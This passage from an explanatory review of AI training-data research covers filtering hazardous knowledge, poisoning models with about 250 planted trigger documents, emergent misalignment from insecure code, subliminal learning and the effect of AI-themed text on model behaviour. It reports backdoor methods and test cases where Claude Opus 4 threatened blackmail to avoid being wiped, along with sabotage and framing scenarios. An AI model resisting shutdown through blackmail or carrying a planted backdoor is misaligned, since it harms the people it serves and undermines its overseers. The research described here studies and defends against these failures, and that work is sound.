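The experiments so far used models far smaller than the best current ones. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot provided a rare large-scale example with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's corpus and its reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* adds that the cyberattack material had entered both stages unintentionally.

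The released model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. The measures therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed. The released model still did better than its predecessor, The Indian Express reports.

The ability to hack probably survived because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. To find a vulnerability, a model has to read code closely, work out what the program will do with unexpected input, and test its guess, as programmers do when they look for bugs. The gradients from ordinary debugging therefore point in much the same direction as those from hacking, so training on one improves the other. Medicine has more facts that a model can't work out from text on other subjects, such as the usual dose of a drug.

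It's also possible that Moonshot's filter missed a lot of material, or that the model was strong enough to learn from the little that remained. Researchers can't tell from the published scores whether the cause was one of these or the overlap with programming. To find out, they could remove increasing amounts of related programming text and see how quickly the hacking score falls, but the model would probably get worse at programming too.

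Moonshot may not have needed a larger reduction. It said it did not want to release parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and its model meets that goal if it is no better at hacking than the best models already available. Someone worried about what an inexperienced criminal could do with the model would set a lower limit on its hacking ability.

### The dispute over filtering

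The most common objection is that filtering removes knowledge people need. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* may miss some of this damage. The models' general scores hardly changed, but the separate test of harmless biology left out questions on virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the subject being removed. Virologists and doctors would be among the first to notice a loss. The strong filter removed any document containing two terms from a list that included "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies". Better classifiers can reduce such losses, and token filtering removes less harmless text, but some facts are useful for both vaccines and weapons, so a filter that removes them will also remove knowledge that medicine needs.

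Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give approved users a full one. They find that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently without training from scratch. This arrangement works for a company that controls access to its models, but scientists who rely on open-weight models would need another way to get the full version.

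Some people at leading developers doubt that filtering is worthwhile. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not think it suitable for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect, Wei wrote, and removing enough to make a model truly unhelpful with them would probably mean cutting a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Models can also increasingly look up information. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen requests and answers, which it can update when someone finds a way around them.

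A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied that others can't judge Wei's account without knowing how thorough the filter was, whether harmless science replaced the removed text, and what kind of test the models took. The researcher added that screening doesn't help once a model's parameters are public. Wei and the researcher may both be right about the models they have in mind. For a company that can watch how people use its model, filtering adds modest protection but does real harm to science. Developers of open-weight models have fewer alternatives, and even a barrier that costs 100 dollars to remove may put off some people who lack the skills or the data. Kimi K3.1 Pro lends some support to Wei's doubts, since it suggests that a strong model can keep much of an ability after its developers remove the most obvious material.

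Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that developers should keep dangerous text and mark it. They took pretrained models and trained them further on papers about risky biology, with a special token before each hazardous sentence. They then taught the models to answer dangerous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. A company would run the model without the token, so users would get the refusals.

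This method, called Token Inoculation, reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP-Bio from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent. The score is below chance because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. On a set of biology, virology and non-scientific questions from MMLU, the score fell from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. Ordinary refusal training lowered the WMDP-Bio score further, to 1.9 per cent, but it also cut the MMLU score to 47.9 per cent because the model refused many harmless questions.

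Lee and colleagues think a model refuses more precisely if it contains the knowledge it is refusing to share. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the dangerous examples from 30 to 100 per cent. Models that kept more dangerous knowledge tended to distinguish better between dangerous and harmless questions, though the correlation was moderate (0.54). Even the main model refused 30 per cent of virology questions when it had to write its own answers.

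This appears to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that removing medical tokens improved refusals. But their models only had to refuse everything medical, which they could do by detecting unfamiliar words. Lee and colleagues wanted a model to refuse some questions about viruses and answer others, which it could not do by detecting unfamiliar words alone. Their method also leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so it is meant only for companies that do not release the parameters.

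The last objection is political, because filters that can remove information about a virus can also remove information about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that people working on AI safety are unintentionally building tools for censors. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling lists of politically sensitive keywords. Such filtering can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Western models have shown signs of self-censorship when prompted in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence on the available text.

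Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop. They recommend independent audits and competition between many models, so that no single developer decides what people can find out. They also note that censorship by filtering requires control over pretraining and a great deal of computation, whereas changing a chatbot's instructions takes almost no resources. And if a developer releases a censored model's parameters, users could restore the removed knowledge, the same weakness that worries biosecurity researchers. History books are easy to obtain, and restoring their contents might be no harder than restoring knowledge of viral proteins.

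## Experiments that add a small amount of data

Filtering removes text that somebody already considers unwanted. Other researchers have instead added a little text to a dataset, or trained a model on text that looked harmless, to see how much the model would change. Their experiments test four assumptions that people vetting a dataset could easily make: that rare items don't matter, that narrow data has narrow effects, that harmful data looks harmful, and that a model won't know a fact if no document states it.

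### A few hundred planted documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that an attacker would have to plant a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, far more than most attackers could plant.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to make a model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers ran every combination with three random seeds.

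The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the phrase as a success, and 250 documents produced rises of more than 200.

A planted document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of a corpus with D tokens is

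share = 420,000 / D

The planted documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's standard corpus of 12 billion tokens, or about one token in 29,000. They made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's 260 billion tokens, or one in 620,000. The extra clean text diluted the planted documents more than twentyfold but did not protect the larger model.

This result is compatible with the weighted sum from learning theory, in which a task with a tiny share of the data hardly affects each training step, because a larger corpus also means more steps. In the formula that Nam and colleagues derived for toy networks, the strength of a skill depends on (dₖ/D)·T, where dₖ is the number of examples that need the skill, D is the size of the corpus, and T is the training time. If a model trains on its corpus once, T grows in proportion to D, so D cancels out, leaving the strength dependent only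 on dₖ. The formula assumes that skills don't share parameters, which is plausible here because ordinary text never contains the phrase, so training on it shouldn't make the model unlearn the response.

The number of examples a model needs also depends on what it has to learn. KataGo kept losing to ring attacks even after training on many ring positions, because rings vary enormously. The planted phrase, by contrast, was always the same, and the model only had to learn one response to it.

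Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model so that a phrase would make it switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of planted examples. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a phrase was present. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

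The experiments show that rare items can matter, but not that 250 documents could turn a commercial chatbot against its users. In the main experiment, the planted documents only made models produce gibberish, and more complicated behaviour may require more documents. The largest corpus was also far smaller than those used to train many recent models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive post-training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

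Filtering could help too. A classifier that removed 99 per cent of the planted documents would leave two or three out of 250, far fewer than the 100 that failed. But a developer who doesn't know what the attacker wants may not know what to filter for.

### Bad code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could make it misbehave more broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want.

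The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that said it was for teaching, such as for a computer security course, and the effect largely disappeared. The code was the same, so the effect seemed to depend on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it. The rate of harmful answers also depended on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that the researchers had selected, but 6 per cent on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

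Fine-tuning on data other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while sets of correct answers to the same kinds of question did not. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when reading through a dataset, had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

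Reinforcement learning could also produce the effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned on other questions. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so the researchers took the result as a sign that training was drawing on something already in the model.

### A persona in the model

Wang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens. They picked the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. One, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

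*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, July 2026) tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Only the description changed, so any difference in the model's activity came from it. Repeating this within one subject gave four main directions of difference, which together form a subspace of the 5,120 dimensions in which the activity can vary. The subspaces for four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

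Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the subspace from its activity:

h(new) = h − Ph

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one token, and Ph is the part of h that lies in the subspace. This step lowered the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that were misaligned from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random subspace of the same size only lowered it to 27.5 per cent.

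Adding activity along the subspace had the opposite effect. In the original model, which had not been trained on the bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent as the strength of the addition increased. A random addition of the same strength had no such effect.

In Nadaf's interpretation, a language model represents what kind of author is writing, because authors who are careless or malicious about one thing tend to be so about others. Competent but harmful answers are evidence of a bad author, so training on them shifts the model's representation of itself and changes its answers on every subject. If the request says the flawed code is for a class, a good author could have written it, so training on it should change the model less.

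The experiment is good evidence that the subspace matters, but it shows less clearly what the subspace contains. Blocking the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data, so Nadaf may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character at all. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, about a third of the misalignment disappeared. All the measurements come from one model.

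The results for this model also gave little support for a difference between insecure and educational code. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, against 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the educational version. Nadaf did find that the first training step raised the probability of misaligned answers more for insecure code, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect that both versions shared.

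Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a model simply takes on an evil persona. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far the original model's internal activity on each test question was from its activity on the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less malicious when this distance was greater (average rank correlation −0.73). Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

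The format of the data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent. Li and colleagues also looked for a common direction of misalignment in the models' activity. The direction in models trained on medical advice was similar to the one in models trained on financial advice, but not to the one in models trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent.

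The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Nadaf found that three separately fine-tuned models had changed in nearly the same direction, but all three were trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions among models trained on bad advice. A model may well have a representation of reckless authors that some datasets activate much more strongly than others.

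If Li and colleagues are right, developers could partly predict where a model will misbehave before fine-tuning it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise find that a model's activity before fine-tuning helps predict its later scores on individual questions. But the distance measure failed when Li and colleagues only rephrased questions or added a few random tokens, even though these changes could make the answers much more or less malicious.

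### Replications and defences

Many models don't show this effect. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. They trained each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did with one. Larger models were generally more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), so developers can't rely on tests of a small model to show that a dataset is safe for a large one.

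Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models often learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned on other subjects. In five of the seven cases of misalignment, stopping training early could have prevented it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. They couldn't inspect GPT-4o partway through training, so they reduced the step size to 3 per cent of its default. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the skill.

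Early stopping worked less well for models trained on bad medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and none could keep 90 per cent of the skill while avoiding misalignment. This is less surprising because advice that endangers patients is already close to what a test of harmful behaviour measures.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that with such a rate a loss of ability can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after very few good examples, largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. Once the researchers removed this difference, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

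Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question resembles its training data. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models general questions, and repeated the questions with an instruction to fill in a code template. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

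| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Plain questions | With the code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Some misalignment appeared with the template even when only 5 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. Training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations did not reliably remove the misalignment.

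The cue doesn't have to be code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

They also found that GPT-4.1, when trained on the educational code, became misaligned if a question said that the task was for educational purposes. The teaching frame in the original experiment had therefore partly hidden the effect. A related defence, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, and leaves it out when people use the model. This prevented misalignment on plain questions, but misalignment could return when a prompt included the instruction or a harmless one with a similar form. The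 problem was smaller when the model trained on answers it had written itself.

So narrow data can have broad effects for some models and datasets, and a reviewer who correctly described the 6,000 programming examples would still have missed their main risk. It is less clear how much this matters for a web corpus, which contains plenty of bad code and bad advice among better text. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The recipe experiment suggests that bad examples in a mixture might affect a model only in certain contexts, which few tests would cover.

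### A preference passed on through numbers

An expert who read the data in these experiments could have seen that the code or advice was bad. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love an animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal.

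*Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that training on such data can pass on misalignment as well as a fondness for owls. The data can therefore be harmful without looking harmful, since a reader would find nothing objectionable in a list of three-digit numbers.

The original condition for this was that the teacher and student start from the same model. A short calculation, which *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out in part, shows why. Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters and θ₀ + εΔ the teacher's, where Δ is the direction of the change that gave the teacher its preference and ε is the size of that change. If training on the teacher's outputs moves the student by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

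‖δ − εΔ‖² − ‖εΔ‖² = ‖δ‖² − 2ε δ·Δ

For a small enough step, this is negative whenever δ·Δ is positive, so the student moves closer to the teacher. Imitation normally makes δ·Δ positive. On any text, including lists of numbers, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by roughly εJΔ, where J is the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the parameters. A gradient step to reduce the squared difference is δ = ηεJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Then δ·Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative.

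The argument only works if J and Δ mean the same thing for both models, which is why the models need a shared starting point. It also doesn't establish whether the student changes enough for the preference to show. And in many of the experiments, the researchers gave the teacher an instruction instead of changing its parameters. Some researchers think the instruction acts like a fixed push to the teacher's internal activity, and that fine-tuning builds the same push into the student.

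Later work has weakened the condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned small teacher models to prefer an animal, then trained student models on numbers the teachers generated. They counted how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much the probability of naming the animal had risen in those runs.

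| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore occur without a shared start, but the effect was usually tiny. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came only after long training that also damaged the student's ability to use language. In some models, the signal was fairly simple. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number occurred about as often as in the teacher's answers. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo.

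The signal can also be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much each token in a teacher's output distinguished a biased model from a neutral one. The five tokens that distinguished them most accounted for about 70 per cent of the total, but a person would still have no reason to suspect those tokens.

### Disagreement over how fragile the effect is

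Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is too fragile to pass on behaviour reliably. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small adapter. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each layer. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They did not find it in Llama 3.1.

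The effect also depended on the standing instruction given with each question. In one experiment, a student model was trained on the output of a teacher model that favoured wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the instruction matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when there was no instruction. Before training, the rate was 8.9 per cent.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced part of this result to the choice of step size. When they tuned the step size separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its parameters trained.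 Training all the parameters could also pass on the preference, but it required far more lists.

Feng and colleagues found that limiting how much a model can change increased what it picked up by accident. Penalising large parameter changes strengthened the effect, as did adding more lists. They suggest that these constraints favour simple solutions. Adopting the teacher's preference may be a simpler way to match its numbers than learning many small details about them.

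Data filters work better against some versions of the effect. In one version, called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference answers ordinary questions, and software removes every answer that refers to the preference. The preference can still pass to another model, even an unrelated one, but later studies found subtle traces of it in the remaining text, which people and AI judges could often detect. For lists of numbers, it is more practical to record which model produced the data and test that model for unwanted traits. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, so this check is also incomplete.

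### Facts that no document states

The last assumption concerns the data that remains after filtering. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could infer a fact from hints spread over many training examples, none of which stated it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One example gave that city's distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometres.

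A single distance only places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around the known one, but three circles are normally enough to locate it. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model couldn't get the answer from a nearby city. They also added small errors to the distances. They hid five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, with 5,045 examples for each.

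The researchers then asked the models which country City 50337 was in, or what people commonly ate there, without showing them any distances. The models gave the right answer more often than they gave that same answer when asked about a different hidden city. This baseline ruled out the possibility that the models simply tended to say "Paris" whichever city they were asked about.

The researchers found the same kind of inference in other tasks. Models that had seen only individual coin tosses could identify whether a coin was biased, and models that had seen only pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function connecting them. When the researchers put up to 200 relevant examples into the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task and essentially failed with the cities and the coins. The models had therefore probably inferred the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling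 examples and reasoning about them when asked.

A developer could therefore remove every sentence that states a fact and still train a model that learns it. But inferring facts from indirect evidence was unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the functions. They were also trained on thousands of examples for each hidden fact, whereas the hints left in a filtered corpus may be few and buried in other text. And the models had already learned a great deal about Paris, so they only had to connect it with a new name, which is much easier than rediscovering a laboratory technique.

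The strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* had apparently not inferred the missing biology from the remaining text, but it was a small model. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task Treutlein and colleagues compared them on, and current models are much stronger than either. A filter that works today may need to be stricter for a more capable model trained on the same text.

What a model learns from one document can also depend on the other documents in its training data. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of the training data confirmed than from sources it contradicted. Reviewers who judge documents one at a time, as nearly all filters do, can't detect such effects.

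## How text about AI affects the behaviour of AI models

Web corpora contain a lot of text about AI, from novels about murderous computers to technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Developers usually tell a chatbot that it is an AI assistant, so what it learned about AI assistants from this text could affect how it acts. If the text mostly describes AI systems that lie and seize power, the model may predict that an AI assistant would do such things, and then do them itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

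### Four versions of one corpus

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Every model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then, in a stage called midtraining, from 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. One model learned from the unfiltered corpus. For another, the researchers used word lists to remove most text about AI, as well as unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The lists flagged 9.3 per cent of the web documents, which the researchers replaced by repeating documents they had kept.

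The other two models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1 per cent of machine-written text about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI behaved badly in one model's extra text and well in the other's. The extra text included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots, and it usually explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the added text included thousands of documents about similar situations. The researchers drew the other 1,503 from textbook chapters on AI safety and wrote no matching documents for them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices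 before post-training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Withheld questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about good AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about good AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the withheld questions. The documents about bad AI raised the rate by six points on the questions they matched but did not raise it on the others. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model and the one with added bad examples had little overall preference for either kind of action.

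Filtering out text about AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions, which is the best evidence that ordinary web text made the models worse. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the comparison can't show that stories about evil AI were responsible. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on unpleasant traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and so answered closer to chance.

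### What post-training changed

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action on 34 per cent of the questions with matching documents. The model with added good examples did so on 9 per cent.

The model with added bad examples did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, with or without the instruction. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned to represent it clearly. But adding bad examples only late in training could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

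These results better fit a weaker version of the self-fulfilling account, in which text about AI affects what a model expects an AI assistant to do, but later training can change or even reverse the effect. They are hard to reconcile with a simple version, in which a model copies whatever its corpus most often shows AI doing. If it did, more bad examples should have made the model worse on the withheld questions and after post-training.

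Even the weaker version rests on limited evidence. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 chip, so the researchers trained each model only once and could not measure how much results vary by chance. The test questions asked models to choose between two written options, which is much easier than acting well during a long task. The added documents also closely resembled the test questions in subject, which may explain much of their success. Adding fiction with admirable AI characters instead, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion, did not help.

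OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 attempt to repeat the experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AI and another on 230,000 of those about bad AI, and left a third copy unchanged. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but gave them no safety training.

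On the original two-option questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. But on five of seven tests based on conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones did about equally well. Of the other two tests, the copy trained on good examples behaved better on the one for blackmail, and the copy trained on bad examples behaved better on the other. Both matched or beat the copy without extra documents on all seven. Average scores did not differ significantly when the models worked as agents, in tests such as coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating.

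OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent in the model, so that it learned good conduct more easily later. If so, whether a document discusses misbehaviour matters more than whether the AI in it behaves well. The company calls the experiments preliminary and notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few.

### The blackmail tests of Claude Opus 4

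Anthropic has applied similar ideas to the models it sells. In 2025 the company reported that AI models from several developers sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handles a company's email, and the messages show that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's newest models, sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

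Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other abilities might have had harmful side effects. Or safety training might have left gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Researchers concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible for how Claude 4 models behaved in the blackmail test. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary conversations, whereas in the test the model acted on its own and used tools such as email. Training a model on new documents before fine-tuning improved its behaviour, even with the same fine-tuning data. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only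 to the character it had learned to play.

Finally, behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues take this as evidence against the first two explanations, but it is better evidence against the first. The run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it could not show whether training on coding or other practical tasks had done damage.

The team then compared several kinds of extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model took the harmful option in three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

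| Extra training data | Tokens (millions) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The examples in which the AI only declined were correct but helped little. Examples in which it made the same choices but gave its reasons helped much more. The advice data worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to give advice. The quality of the advice data depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

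Training on data that resembled the tests also made the tests less informative. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. Many described difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut harmful behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

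A difference in style may explain why Anthropic's stories worked when the *Huckleberry Finn* stories failed. Anthropic's stories narrated how the AI made its decisions, whereas the AI in the *Huckleberry Finn* stories was often a minor character. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features a story needs, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### Did fiction cause the blackmail?

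Anthropic has made three claims about the cause, each more specific than the last. The broadest is that the behaviour came from pretraining, and the experiments with added documents give this some support. Kutasov and colleagues add that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AI from science fiction. In a post on X, which Leistner quotes in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, the company said the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

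The researchers did not test either of the narrower claims. To do so, they could have pretrained one model on Claude's usual corpus and another on a copy without stories about evil AI, given both the same post-training, and compared their blackmail rates. Instead, they showed that stories about good AI reduce the behaviour. We would expect this result if stories about evil AI had caused the behaviour, but stories about good AI might also reduce it if it had another cause.

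*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical essay from May 2026, makes this objection. Hyperstition here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. In the discussion below the essay, its author gives two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude may have learned from stories about people blackmailing each other and cast itself as the resentful employee. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak tendency to seek power, and it could see that blackmail would work. In either case, training on many stories about well-behaved AI might have outweighed the original cause.

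One reader replied that the experiments are still useful evidence, because they show that what a model learns before post-training can affect its behaviour afterwards. The same reader thought the test had probably contributed to the blackmail, since it supplied an affair and a threat and left few other ways for the story to continue. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. The test's blackmail rate is therefore a poor guide to how often Claude would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

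Other critics object to where the explanation puts the blame. Vermes, in *Anthropic Says Claude Turned Evil for a Bizarre Reason*, accuses the company of blaming the internet for its own poor training. Anthropic's post did admit that post-training at the time "wasn't making it better", and the report is largely about fixing that. The hyperstition essay adds that, even if the theory is right, the company that chose to train on the stories is responsible. Most of the writers didn't know their stories would be used this way, and the essay warns that blaming them could discourage people from writing about AI risks.

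### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

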